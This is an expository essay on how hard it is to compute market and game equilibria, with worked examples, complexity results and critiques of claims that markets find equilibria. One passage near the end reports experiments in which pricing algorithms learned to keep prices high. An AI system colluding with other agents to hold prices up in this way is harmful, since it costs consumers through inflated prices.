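Suppose Ann and Bob each have a budget of 1, and a seller has one unit of apples and one of bread. Ann and Bob have linear utilities. Ann gets 3 per unit of apples and 1 per unit of bread, while Bob gets 2 and 1. Bread should go to Bob, who values it more relative to apples. Ann's equilibrium share x of the apples maximizes log(3x) + log(3 − 2x), so x = 3/4. Ann's utility is then 2.25 and Bob's is 1.5.

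The prices come from the same calculation. A little extra of a good raises buyer i's term in the sum at a rate of bᵢ times the buyer's value for the good, divided by uᵢ. For apples this rate is 3/2.25 = 4/3 for Ann and 2/1.5 = 4/3 for Bob. For bread it is 0.44 for Ann and 0.67 for Bob. We set each good's price to the highest of its rates, so apples cost 4/3 and bread costs 2/3. At the optimum, a good goes only to buyers whose rate equals its price, since otherwise moving some of it to a buyer with a higher rate would raise the sum. Each buyer therefore gets only the goods with the highest utility per unit of money and spends exactly their budget. Ann spends 3/4 × 4/3 = 1, and Bob spends 1/4 × 4/3 + 2/3 = 1.

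This equilibrium does not maximize total utility. Giving Ann all the apples would raise the total from 3.75 to 4, but Bob's utility would fall to 1.

The optimization problem is easy because it is convex, which means that any division that no small change can improve is the best one overall. An algorithm therefore cannot get stuck at a worse division. For linear utilities, polynomial-time algorithms find the exact equilibrium. The same optimization problem covers buyers who want goods in fixed proportions, such as one wheel to two pedals, but the prices may then be irrational numbers, which an algorithm can only approximate.

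In an exchange economy, the weights bᵢ are the traders' incomes, which depend on the prices the program is supposed to find. Another convex program finds the equilibrium when utilities are linear, but the problem becomes hard when traders want goods in fixed proportions.

### Goods that are substitutes

The oldest idea for reaching an equilibrium is to raise a good's price when traders want more of it than is available and lower the price when they want less. Economists call this tâtonnement, French for groping. In Ann and Bob's exchange economy, traders want 16 apples when an apple costs 0.5, so the price rises. When an apple costs 1, they want only 10, so the price falls. It settles at 0.75.

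Arrow, Henry Block and Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1959 that this process converges whenever all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that raising the price of one good increases the total demand for every other. To see why, suppose that bread is the most overpriced good, at 20% above its equilibrium price. If every price were 20% too high, incomes would be too, and traders would want exactly the equilibrium quantities. But the other prices are lower than that, and because the goods are substitutes, this reduces the demand for bread below its supply, and its price falls. By the same argument, the price of the most underpriced good rises, so the prices approach an equilibrium.

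Bruno Codenotti, Benton McCune and Kasturi Varadarajan proved in 2005 that a version with discrete steps reaches an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

### A game inside a market

Codenotti, Saberi and colleagues showed in *Leontief Economies Encode Nonzero Sum Two-Player Games* how to turn any two-player game into a Leontief economy, an exchange economy in which traders want goods in fixed proportions. The economy's equilibria match the game's Nash equilibria one to one.

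We can apply their construction to the game in which two hunters can catch a stag together, worth 3 to each, or either can catch a hare alone, worth 1. The payoffs have to be positive, so we add 1 to each, which doesn't change the equilibria. Stag is then worth 4 to a hunter if the other also chooses it and 1 otherwise, and Hare is always worth 2.

The economy has one trader for each strategy of each hunter, and each trader brings one unit of their own good. Traders want only the goods of the other hunter's traders, in proportion to the payoffs that the other hunter's strategies get against the trader's own strategy. Against Stag, the other hunter gets 4 from Stag and 2 from Hare, so a Stag trader wants 4 units of the other hunter's stag good for every 2 units of the hare good. A Hare trader wants 1 unit of the stag good for every 2 units of the hare good.

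Suppose the second hunter's Stag trader buys s of these sets and the Hare trader buys h. They use 4s + h units of the first hunter's stag good and 2s + 2h units of the hare good. There is one unit of each, so

4s + h ≤ 1 and 2s + 2h ≤ 1.

The left-hand sides are also the first hunter's payoffs from Stag and Hare against an opponent who gives them weights s and h. A good with a positive price must sell out, so its strategy has a payoff of exactly 1. If a good is free, its strategy has a payoff of at most 1, and its trader has no income and buys nothing, so the strategy has weight zero. The strategies with positive weight are therefore exactly those whose goods have positive prices, and they all have the highest payoff, as Nash's test requires. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the probabilities.

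Both sides behave alike in all three equilibria of this economy.

| Sets per Stag trader | Sets per Hare trader | Price of stag goods | Price of hare goods | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Both choose Stag |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | Both choose Hare |
| 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | Each chooses Stag with probability 1/3 |

The correspondence does not preserve preferences among equilibria. Both hunters prefer the equilibrium in which they choose Stag, but the Hare traders get nothing in the corresponding market equilibrium. All three market equilibria are Pareto-optimal by the welfare theorem, and the traders disagree about which is best.

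Finding an equilibrium of these economies is PPAD-hard because finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is. Huang and Teng, in *On the Approximation and Smoothed Complexity of Leontief Market Equilibria*, extended this to approximate equilibria whose permitted error shrinks polynomially as the market grows. Gilboa and Zemel's results also carry over, so it is NP-hard to decide whether such an economy has a second equilibrium, or an equilibrium in which given goods have positive prices.

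Codenotti and his co-authors also observed that every market with a known polynomial-time algorithm had a convex set of equilibria, meaning that every point on the line segment between two equilibria is also an equilibrium. The three price lists in the table are isolated from one another, so they don't form a convex set.

Economists often describe a trader by an elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two goods in the trader's bundle shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. It is 0 for a trader who wants goods in fixed proportions and 1 for Cobb–Douglas utilities. A polynomial-time algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium for exchange economies in which every trader has an elasticity of at least 1/2. Chen, Paparas and Yannakakis (2012), in *The Complexity of Non-Monotone Markets*, proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for any constant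 elasticity between 0 and 1/2.

### Markets with no equilibrium

An exchange economy that violates Arrow and Debreu's conditions may have no equilibrium, and Codenotti and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. Their proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether a given good can have a positive price in equilibrium. They add to the original economy a trader who wants only that good and owns only a new good that nobody wants. The new good's price is zero, so the new trader has no income. If the given good were free, this trader would want an unlimited amount of it, and the market could not clear. If it has a positive price, the trader can buy nothing and has no effect. The enlarged economy therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original has one in which the good has a positive price.

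For linear utilities, a condition that Gale found in 1976 makes it easy to check whether an equilibrium exists.

### Utilities made of straight pieces

A small change to linear utilities can make a market's equilibrium hard to compute. For example, a buyer might get utility 5 from the first loaf of bread and 1 from each further loaf, with total utility being the sum over all goods. Such utilities are called separable and piecewise-linear. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2009) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* that finding even an approximate equilibrium of an exchange economy with these utilities is PPAD-complete. Later work extended the result to Fisher markets.

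A newer proof builds logic gates out of buyers and uses the price of a good to represent a bit. Suppose a buyer with a budget of 4 always buys half a unit of an input good first, then spends the rest on an output good. Other buyers take some of the output good, leaving half a unit. If the input's price is q, the buyer has 4 − q/2 left to spend on that half unit, so the output's price must be 8 − q. The buyer therefore works as a NOT gate, since a high input price gives a low output price and a low input price gives a high one.

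*Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) uses gates of this general kind to prove that, for any fixed ε below 1/11, it is PPAD-complete to find prices at which the demand for every good is within a fraction ε of its supply. Achieving the same error in exchange economies is PPAD-hard. Earlier proofs for exchange economies covered only an unknown, extremely small error, so they left open whether an algorithm could clear a market well enough for practical purposes. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) raised the limit for Fisher markets from 1/11 to 1/9, even when all buyers have the same budget.

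One can instead clear the market exactly and give buyers worse bundles than the best they can afford. A polynomial-time algorithm gives every buyer at least half of the best utility available at the prices by maximizing the product of the buyers' utilities, much as the Eisenberg–Gale program does. The 1/9 paper proves that guaranteeing some fraction closer to 1 is PPAD-hard if the PCP conjecture for PPAD is true. It also proves that hardness for a broad class of these markets would imply the conjecture. OpenAI has announced a proof of a stronger form of the conjecture, in the October manuscript that Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, list as *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: A quasilinear reduction*. If that proof is correct, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that fraction unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial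 time.

### Prices that solve polynomial equations

In markets, as in games with three or more players, exact equilibria can be harder to find than approximate ones. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding an exact market equilibrium is FIXP-complete when the input is a circuit for the economy's excess demand, the amount by which demand for each good exceeds supply at given prices.

A transformation by Hirofumi Uzawa shows the connection with fixed points. Let f be any continuous function that turns a list of prices adding up to 1 into another such list. Write p·f(p) for the sum, over all goods, of the price in p times the price in f(p). Define the excess demand as

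z(p) = f(p) − (p·f(p) / p·p)·p.

Multiplying each good's excess demand by its price and adding up gives 0, as Walras's law requires. The excess demands are all zero only if f(p) is a multiple of p. Since the entries of p add up to 1, as do those of f(p), this means f(p) = p, so the equilibria are the fixed points of f. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed in the 1970s that almost any function that obeys Walras's law is the excess demand of some economy of ordinary traders.

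Those traders' preferences can be complicated, however, so this left open how hard it is to compute an equilibrium in particular kinds of economy. In *Leontief Exchange Markets Can Solve Multivariate Polynomial Equations*, Garg, Mehta and colleagues (2014) settled the question for traders who want goods in fixed proportions. Given a system of polynomial equations with solutions in a bounded region, they construct an economy with one good for each unknown, and the equilibrium prices of those goods are the solutions.

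The key step is to make one price equal the product of two others. A trader brings one unit of good A and wants only good C. The other traders in this part of the economy leave over an amount of C equal to the price of good B. If B costs 0.6 and C costs 0.5, the trader must buy 0.6 units of C for 0.3. The trader's only income is the price of A, so A must cost 0.3. The difficult part of the proof is ensuring that the other traders leave over exactly the right amount of C without knowing the price of B in advance.

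The equilibrium conditions of a three-player game are polynomial equations, such as 3qr = 1 for the hunters, so finding an exact equilibrium of these economies is FIXP-hard. The problem was already known to be in FIXP. Garg and colleagues also proved that deciding whether such an economy has an equilibrium is ∃ℝ-complete.

The table compares three kinds of utility. "Polynomial" means that a polynomial-time algorithm can find the prices to any chosen number of digits.

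| Utilities | Finding an equilibrium with fixed budgets | Finding an equilibrium of an exchange economy | Deciding whether an exchange economy has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Fixed proportions | Polynomial | FIXP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Separable, piecewise-linear | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete | NP-complete |

*FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) lists membership in FIXP as proved for exact equilibria with a constant elasticity of substitution, but gives no proof of hardness.

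### Markets for rooms

Computing an equilibrium with linear utilities and fixed budgets becomes hard once each buyer must end up with exactly one item. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way to assign, say, n rooms to n students without real money. Each student gets one unit of artificial money and uses it to buy probabilities of getting each room, which must add up to 1. A lottery with those probabilities then assigns the rooms.

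Liu, Tao and Yan (2026), in *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria*, proved that finding an exact equilibrium of this market is FIXP-complete, as Vazirani and Yannakakis had conjectured. If the PCP conjecture for PPAD is true, finding an equilibrium to within some constant error is PPAD-hard, and Liu and colleagues treat OpenAI's manuscript as having settled that conjecture. But they also give a polynomial-time algorithm with an error of about 0.0756. If utilities range from 0 to 1, each student overspends by at most 7.56% and could gain at most 0.0756 in utility by choosing another lottery that costs 1.

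If each student assigns only two different values to the rooms, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an exact equilibrium. Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) proved in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* that with three values, such as 0, 1/2 and 1, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the allowed error is inversely proportional to the number of students.

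### Scarf's cycle

Even when an equilibrium is trivial to compute, price adjustment may not reach it. Herbert Scarf gave the classic example in 1960, with three goods and three traders who each bring one unit of one good. The first trader wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, the second wants goods 2 and 3, and the third wants goods 3 and 1.

The first trader's income is p₁, and a set of one unit each of goods 1 and 2 costs p₁ + p₂, so this trader buys p₁/(p₁ + p₂) sets. Calculating the others' purchases in the same way gives the excess demands:

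- z₁ = p₃/(p₃ + p₁) − p₂/(p₁ + p₂);
- z₂ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂) − p₃/(p₂ + p₃);
- z₃ = p₂/(p₂ + p₃) − p₁/(p₃ + p₁).

They are all zero when the three prices are equal, and each trader then swaps half a unit of their own good for half a unit of another. There is no other equilibrium.

Suppose each price changes at a rate equal to its good's excess demand. The sum of the squared prices then changes at the rate 2(p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + p₃z₃), which is 0 by Walras's law. The product p₁p₂p₃ is also constant, because its rate of change simplifies to

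p₂(p₃ − p₁) + p₃(p₁ − p₂) + p₁(p₂ − p₃) = 0.

If the prices start at 1.4, 1 and 0.2, their squares add up to 3 and their product is 0.28. The only equilibrium with the same sum of squares has all prices equal to 1, and its product is 1, so the prices can never reach it or converge to it. The price of good 1 falls and the price of good 2 rises until the prices are 0.2, 1.4 and 1. They then pass through 1, 0.2 and 1.4, return to their starting values, and repeat the cycle forever.

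The 1959 convergence proof does not apply because the goods are not substitutes. When the price of good 2 rises, the first trader buys less of good 1 as well.

In 1967 Scarf published a general algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium by following a path through small cells of the space of prices. It always finishes, but its running time has no polynomial bound. Huang and Teng showed that the problem stays hard even after small random changes to the traders' goods and proportions. No algorithm finds approximate equilibria of the changed economies in average time polynomial in the economy's size and in one over the size of the changes, unless randomized algorithms can solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time.

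## What the hardness results imply for claims about markets

Economists can compute an equilibrium with Scarf's algorithm or its successors. Traders do no such computation, yet economists often assume that buying and selling leads to the equilibrium anyway. The computer scientist Kamal Jain objected in a remark theorists often repeat: "If your laptop can't find it, neither can the market." Daskalakis (2017) attributes a version of the remark to Jain in lecture slides, under the heading "Universality requires tractability".

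### The laptop argument

Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Every market reaches an equilibrium quickly.
2. A computer can simulate any market, with an amount of work that grows only polynomially with the numbers of traders, goods and trades.
3. A computer can therefore find an equilibrium of any market quickly, by simulating the market until it settles.
4. No computer can find an equilibrium of every market quickly, because the problem is PPAD-hard and PPAD contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm solves.

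Anyone who believes that PPAD contains hard problems must accept either that some markets do not reach equilibrium quickly or that a computer cannot simulate them efficiently. Jain assumes that a computer can, and concludes that some markets do not reach equilibrium quickly.

Daskalakis and colleagues argue that an equilibrium concept should apply to every game, be a natural prediction of behaviour, and be efficient to compute. They call it "ludicrous" to expect people to arrive at an equilibrium that the world's fastest computers would need lifetimes of the universe to find. Nash's theorem guarantees that every game has an equilibrium, but the PPAD-hardness results suggest that some of these equilibria can't be found in practice. In Plus' *Elusive equilibria*, Daskalakis calls this work "a critique of Nash's theorem" from a computational perspective.

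A single family of hard games is enough to weaken a theory that claims to predict behaviour in every game. A claim about one market, such as the wheat market, needs evidence about that market.

### Simulating the traders

Roughgarden argues that a computer can simulate a market. Scientists do not yet understand how a person chooses a strategy, but they have no reason to think that a program could not, in principle, imitate the choice closely enough. A group's behaviour is a sequence of such choices, so if the numbers of people and interactions are polynomial, the work of simulating them all is too. Roughgarden adds that there is no empirical evidence that people compute equilibria better than polynomial-time algorithms do.

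The hardness results apply even to an algorithm that knows every trader's preferences, which no real computer does. Traders who know only their own preferences have a harder task because they must also exchange information, and for Nash equilibria the amount they must exchange can be enormous.

Traders also work at the same time, whereas a simple program takes one step after another. But a billion traders can do at most a billion times as much work as one. If the best method takes 2ⁿ steps on an input of length n, a billion traders who divide the work perfectly can handle inputs only about 30 units longer than one trader can in the same time.

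In practice people duplicate each other's work. *How Computational Complexity Can Restore General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods* (Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 20 people each looked for the most valuable selection of ten items that fitted within a limit. Individually they tried 3.6% of the possible selections, and together they tried 42.1%, about 12 times as many.

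### Confusing the two kinds of hardness

Finding the best equilibrium of a game is NP-hard, while finding any equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Many accounts blur the difference. *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (Maymin, 2010) describes earlier research as if the answer to P versus NP determined whether markets clear. If P = NP, finding an equilibrium is easy, but it could also be easy if P ≠ NP.

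*The Complexity of Coordination* (Taghawi-Nejad and Veetil, 2017) mentions the "NP computational complexity of Nash equilibria" in its abstract. A blog post by Information Transfer Economics (2016) concludes directly from the hardness of computing equilibria that "the market is probably not a Nash equilibrium". That would follow only if the market in question were one of the hard cases.

The two results challenge different claims about markets. The NP-hardness of finding the best equilibrium casts doubt on the claim that markets generally settle on the best one, but not on the claim that they settle. A market can settle into a poor equilibrium without solving an NP-hard problem. The students in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's effort experiment settled easily, but most settled on the lowest effort.

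Economists who call a competitive market efficient usually rely on the first welfare theorem, under which every competitive equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. The market does not have to search for a good equilibrium, so the NP-hardness results do not undermine this claim. A critic has to argue that the market may not reach any equilibrium, and that argument depends on the PPAD-hardness results.

### Worst cases and ordinary markets

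The laptop argument produces a contradiction only if economists claim that every market reaches equilibrium quickly. The weaker claim that most actual markets do so is consistent with everything complexity theorists have proved. Roughgarden reports that economists often reply this way, and agrees that the games in the hardness proofs have an elaborate structure that seems unlikely to occur in real life. Polynomial-time algorithms can find equilibria in many economies with substitutable goods, and software solves many small games in seconds.

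The reply still needs a proof that equilibria are easy to compute in a given kind of market, because intuition can be wrong. Many researchers believed that equilibria were easier to compute in markets with fixed budgets than in exchange economies, until Chen and Teng (2009) proved that fixed budgets do not make the problem easier when utilities are separable and piecewise-linear.

Congestion games, such as commuters' choice of routes, are potential games, so players who switch one at a time to a better strategy always end in a pure equilibrium. But Roughgarden describes some with n players and two strategies each in which this takes at least 2ᶜⁿ switches from some starting points, for a constant c > 0, whatever order the players move in. This result doesn't depend on any assumption about P or NP.

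Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game by any method is also at least as hard as every problem in the class PLS, which contains problems solvable by improving a score step by step until no step improves it. Researchers expect some of these problems to have no polynomial-time algorithm.

The difficulty partly disappears if the players accept an approximation. Suppose all commuters can choose among the same routes, and delays do not rise too abruptly with traffic. If each commuter switches only when it saves at least, say, 5% of their travel time, they reach an approximate equilibrium after a polynomial number of switches. But if commuters have different routes available, finding even an approximate equilibrium can be PLS-hard.

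### Approximate, missing and designed equilibria

A real market does not have to clear exactly. The bread market works even though shops throw away unsold bread every day. But this resolves the conflict between the hardness results and claims that markets find equilibria only if approximate equilibria are easier to find. In markets with fixed budgets and piecewise-linear utilities, they may not be, because finding prices that bring every good's demand within 9% of its supply is still PPAD-complete. Some markets may tolerate larger errors, and others may not belong to this hard class.

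Prices in some markets may never reach equilibrium. In Scarf's economy, they circle the equilibrium forever, even though it can be calculated by hand. In a real economy, tastes and technology also change, so the equilibrium may move before prices reach it. People still trade in such a market, but an economist who uses the equilibrium to predict prices will be wrong.

People can also design a market so that its outcome is easy to find. Roughgarden's example is the job market for new doctors. Suppose 1,000 doctors and 1,000 hospitals with one place each have ranked one another. Each doctor applies to their favourite hospital, and each hospital provisionally keeps its favourite applicant and rejects the others. Rejected doctors then apply to the next hospital on their lists, and this continues until nobody is rejected.

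No doctor applies to the same hospital twice, so the process takes at most a million applications, even though there are more possible matchings than the estimated number of atoms in the known universe. The outcome is also stable, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. If a doctor prefers another hospital, that hospital has already rejected them for someone it ranks higher. A version of this procedure was in use several years before David Gale and Lloyd Shapley analysed it.

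### Trade without an auctioneer

In the standard model of a market, an auctioneer adjusts prices until the market clears. Robert Axtell argued in *The Complexity of Exchange* (1999) that this model is unrealistic because fixed points are hard to compute. He proposed instead a model in which pairs of people in a large population meet and trade repeatedly, and described this process as a massively parallel computation that converges to a Pareto-optimal allocation.

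The economy of Ann and Bob shows how this differs from finding a competitive equilibrium. Ann brings 12 apples and Bob brings 12 loaves. In the competitive equilibrium, Ann sells 8 apples for 6 loaves. If Ann bargains well, she might instead get 8 loaves for 6 apples. She would then want at least 2/3 of a loaf for another apple, and Bob would give at most 2/3 of a loaf for one, so neither can gain from further trade. If Bob bargains well, Ann might sell 9 apples for 4.8 loaves, and again neither could gain from further trade.

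All three outcomes are Pareto-optimal, and Ann and Bob can reach any of them by making trades that help them both. Computing a competitive equilibrium is hard because it requires finding the Pareto-optimal allocation in which each person's purchases cost exactly as much as their own goods are worth at the final prices. Decentralised trade does not have to meet that condition.

The tradeoff, according to the journal version (Axtell 2005), is that different people pay different prices for the same good and trading changes the distribution of wealth. The outcome can also lie outside the core, meaning that some group of traders could have done better by trading only among themselves. Axtell adds that the process is always stable but path-dependent, so the result depends on who happens to trade with whom.

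This model supports the view that markets allocate goods efficiently, but it does not predict that they reach competitive prices. Axtell's objection to the auctioneer is also too general, because it relies on the running time of algorithms for arbitrary economies, and there are fast algorithms for economies with gross substitutes.

In *The Dynamics of General Equilibrium*, Gintis defends decentralised trade with a simulation. He blames the instability of the auctioneer's process on public prices, which make everyone react to the same signal at the same time. In his simulated economy, which has several sectors with production and exchange, each agent keeps private prices. The model is stable, and private prices also stabilise economies in which the auctioneer's process fails.

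Taghawi-Nejad and Veetil take a similar approach to Nash equilibria. Their simple agents interact on a scale-free network, in which a few agents have many links and most have few, and reach an equilibrium in reasonable time. They conclude that the computational hardness of Nash equilibria does not make the concept less relevant to the real world.

Simulations in which a population quickly reaches equilibrium show that the simulated cases are easy, which is useful evidence if real markets resemble those cases. They do not refute the hardness results, because a computer simulation that reached equilibrium quickly in every game or economy would itself be the fast algorithm that theorists believe does not exist.

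### Equilibrium as a description

Some economists object that nobody in a market is trying to solve the equilibrium equations. An equilibrium might describe the state in which a market comes to rest, without anyone having computed it, just as the equations describe where the water comes to rest in a hydraulic machine. Irving Fisher designed such a machine in 1891, which Daskalakis shows in his slides, to calculate the equilibrium of an economy with three people and three goods.

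The laptop argument applies whether or not the traders intend to compute anything. If a machine came to rest quickly for every economy, and a computer could follow its motion step by step, the computer would quickly find an equilibrium for each economy. But Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou encoded exponentially long paths in a cube, which suggests that the machine would take very long to settle for some economies.

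The reply is stronger when an equilibrium already exists. Traders who have long followed a convention do not need to search for one. Each only has to notice that changing their own behaviour would not help, which takes little effort. The hardness results concern the search for an equilibrium, so they make it harder to explain how people reached one, or how they would find a new one after a large change, but they do not challenge the claim that people stay in one.

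Economists also have to compute equilibria to make predictions, such as how a new tax will change prices. If computing the new equilibrium takes longer than the tax will last, the theory is useless for that prediction even if it is correct.

### Hard budgets in the laboratory

While the laptop argument concerns a whole market, Bossaerts, Ioannidis, Woods and Yadav studied the difficulty that each trader faces. When goods come in whole units, choosing the best affordable bundle is NP-hard and closely related to packing a bag with the most valuable items it can hold. Bossaerts and colleagues propose that this difficulty helps markets to clear.

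In ten sessions at the University of Cambridge in 2024, 180 participants traded in 16 three-minute periods. In each period, a quarter of the participants were sellers and the rest were investors. Each seller started with two units of each of three assets, which were worthless to sellers, and each investor started with cash. In one version, the assets were worth £1.20, £2.40 and £3.00 to an investor, who was paid only for the first unit of each. With two units of each asset for every three investors, an equilibrium requires every investor to hold two different assets and each of the three possible pairs to be equally common.

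In the competitive equilibrium, every investor solves their budget problem perfectly, so all three pairs of assets must leave an investor equally well off. If each investor has £3.20, the prices are £0.10, £1.30 and £1.90. Every asset then gives a profit of £1.10, and every investor ends with £5.40. If each has only £2.80, no competitive equilibrium exists, because equal profits require the two most valuable assets to cost at least £3.00 together.

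Bossaerts and colleagues suggest a different outcome, which they call a complexity compensating equilibrium. Suppose the prices are £0.50, £1.30 and £1.70, and each investor has £3.20. An investor who looks for the best value per pound buys the two cheapest assets and ends with £5.00. One who compares more combinations finds the two most valuable assets and ends with £5.60. Investors with the same goal then buy different pairs because some search harder than others, so the market can clear.

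The table compares the investors' final earnings in these two predictions with the average in the sessions that used the same payoffs and cash.

| Pair held at the end | Competitive equilibrium | Example with unequal effort | Average in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The £1.20 and £2.40 assets | £5.40 | £5.00 | £4.42 |
| The £1.20 and £3.00 assets | £5.40 | £5.20 | £4.49 |
| The £2.40 and £3.00 assets | £5.40 | £5.60 | £5.44 |

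Across the experiment, 4,121 trades moved about 90% of the assets from sellers to investors. Investors ended a period with a pair 68.6% of the time and held the three pairs about equally often. The price of the least valuable asset was usually five to ten times its competitive level. Bossaerts and colleagues conclude that the data are inconsistent with the competitive equilibrium. They also find that prices tended to return to a region where budget problems of this type are typically hardest to solve.

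The result is good evidence against the competitive equilibrium in this setting, but weaker evidence that computational difficulty caused the departure from it. With three assets there are only eight bundles to compare, and NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows with the number of goods. Bossaerts and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the payoffs, as they did, may mean the problem is no longer NP-hard.

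Prices also moved a great deal. At 58% of trades, at least one pair was too expensive for an investor's budget, usually the best one. Some investors may therefore have earned more because they were quicker or luckier. The experiment had no comparison market with an easy budget problem to separate these explanations. Bossaerts and colleagues tested conditions that their equilibrium must satisfy, but did not prove that it exists in general.

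The experiment also shows that the converse of Jain's remark is false. A laptop finds the competitive equilibrium of this market instantly, but the market did not reach it.

### Patterns in past prices

Maymin's claim that markets are efficient if and only if P = NP refers to weak-form efficiency, a different sense of the word. A market is efficient in this sense if nobody can predict future prices from past ones, so studying price charts earns nothing. Weak-form efficiency has no direct connection with computing an equilibrium.

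Maymin considers trading strategies that look at whether an asset rose or fell on each of the last t days and then either buy it or stay out. For one asset, the best such strategy is easy to find by adding up the past returns that followed each pattern of rises and falls, and buying after the patterns with a positive total. With many assets and a limited budget, choosing which opportunities to take is the knapsack problem, in which we look for the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Here an item's size is the asset's price and its value is the asset's later return. The knapsack problem is NP-complete, so Maymin concludes that if P ≠ NP, traders will miss profitable strategies and prices will not reflect all past information.

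But traders can remove a predictable pattern without solving the knapsack problem. If prices usually rise after a certain pattern, a trader can profit from it without knowing the best way to combine it with every other pattern. Finding one such pattern is easy by Maymin's own method.

The knapsack problem is also among the easiest NP-hard problems in practice. The number of steps in a standard method is the number of items times the size of the budget. For 10,000 items and a budget of $1 million counted in cents, that is 10¹² steps, which a laptop can do in less than an hour. Fast algorithms can also guarantee 99% of the highest possible profit, so what they miss is small. This weakens Maymin's argument that approximations matter little in finance because a single missed strategy can be worth a fortune.

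For the other direction, Maymin turns a formula into orders on a stock exchange. Each variable becomes a stock, and each clause becomes an order to carry out exactly one of three trades. For example, the clause (x or y or not-z) becomes "buy X, or buy Y, or sell Z". An efficient market would supposedly fill all the orders whenever there was a profitable way to do so, which would solve 3-SAT.

No exchange offered such orders when Maymin wrote. The argument also has a gap, because the market can fill one order by buying X from the trader's list and another by selling X. All the orders can therefore be filled even if the formula has no satisfying assignment.

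Another objection is that a sensible definition of efficiency allows patterns to survive when finding them costs more than they are worth. Maymin replies that students and hobbyists search for patterns at no cost because they enjoy it or learn from it. That may be true of simple patterns, but running computers for a very long search still costs money.

If more data makes patterns harder to find, unknown strategies should become more profitable as price records grow. Maymin also offers evidence for this from momentum trading, which buys recent winners and sells recent losers. It returned −6.56% in 1927–1940, 3.65% in 1941–1965 and 5.10% in 1965–1989, while the number of monthly records in the main US database rose from 125,000 to 1.75 million. Three periods and one strategy are very little evidence. Testing momentum is also computationally trivial, so NP-hardness cannot explain its survival.

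A sequel, *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (Maymin, 2026), argues that computational limits prevent firms from colluding. Firms that agree to keep prices high must detect cheating, and Maymin proves that a version of this detection problem is NP-hard. The argument also assumes that no fast algorithm does noticeably better than a coin toss on the cases that arise in the market, which is a much stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

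The proof does not describe a problem that a cartel would face. It uses an agreement in which all firms charge the same price whatever the demand, and every firm in Maymin's model sees every price, so a firm can spot cheating just by looking at the prices. Maymin predicts that artificial intelligence will push markets towards collusion, and cites experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high. Those algorithms are ordinary, fast programs, so the experiments suggest that firms can collude without solving NP-hard problems.

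### What the results rule out

The items below assume that P ≠ NP and that PPAD contains problems with no polynomial-time algorithm, except where they state otherwise.

- A general guarantee that markets reach equilibrium quickly. Such a guarantee would cover the economies in the PPAD-hardness proofs, and simulating them would solve every problem in PPAD. The only escape is to deny that a computer can simulate traders, and nobody has given evidence for that.
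- A universal rule for adjusting prices that always gets close to equilibrium in polynomial time. The hardness results for approximate equilibria cover errors of several per cent, so allowing the market a little slack does not restore the guarantee.
- The claim that players in a game can be relied on to find the best of several equilibria. Finding one with even a millionth of the best total payoff is NP-hard, so an optimistic prediction needs a reason specific to the game, such as an obvious focal point or a small number of players.
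- The hope that large numbers of traders or faster computers will remove the difficulty. Both multiply the available computing power, while the work in the hard cases grows faster than any polynomial.
- A general method by which players who know only their own payoffs quickly reach a Nash equilibrium. This follows from the amount of information they would have to exchange, so it holds even if P = NP.

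### What the results leave open

- Whether any particular market reaches equilibrium quickly. A theorem about the worst economies of every size does not say which of them exist. Answering this question takes data on what people buy, how readily they substitute one good for another, and how prices respond.
- Whether markets produce good outcomes without reaching equilibrium. Ann and Bob can exhaust all the gains from trade at prices that no auctioneer would have announced. A market can also waste some gains and still be very useful.
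- Whether a central planner would do better. A planner who wanted to compute a competitive equilibrium would face the same PPAD-hard problem, and would first have to collect everyone's preferences. Maymin likewise warns against reading the link between computation and efficiency as an argument for government intervention.
- Whether people remain in an equilibrium they have already reached. Each person can check whether switching would help, without solving any hard problem.
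- Whether the assumptions are true. Many theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for about 25 years before OpenAI refuted it with a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. A polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD would remove the laptop argument's objection to markets, but it would not prove that markets use anything like that algorithm.
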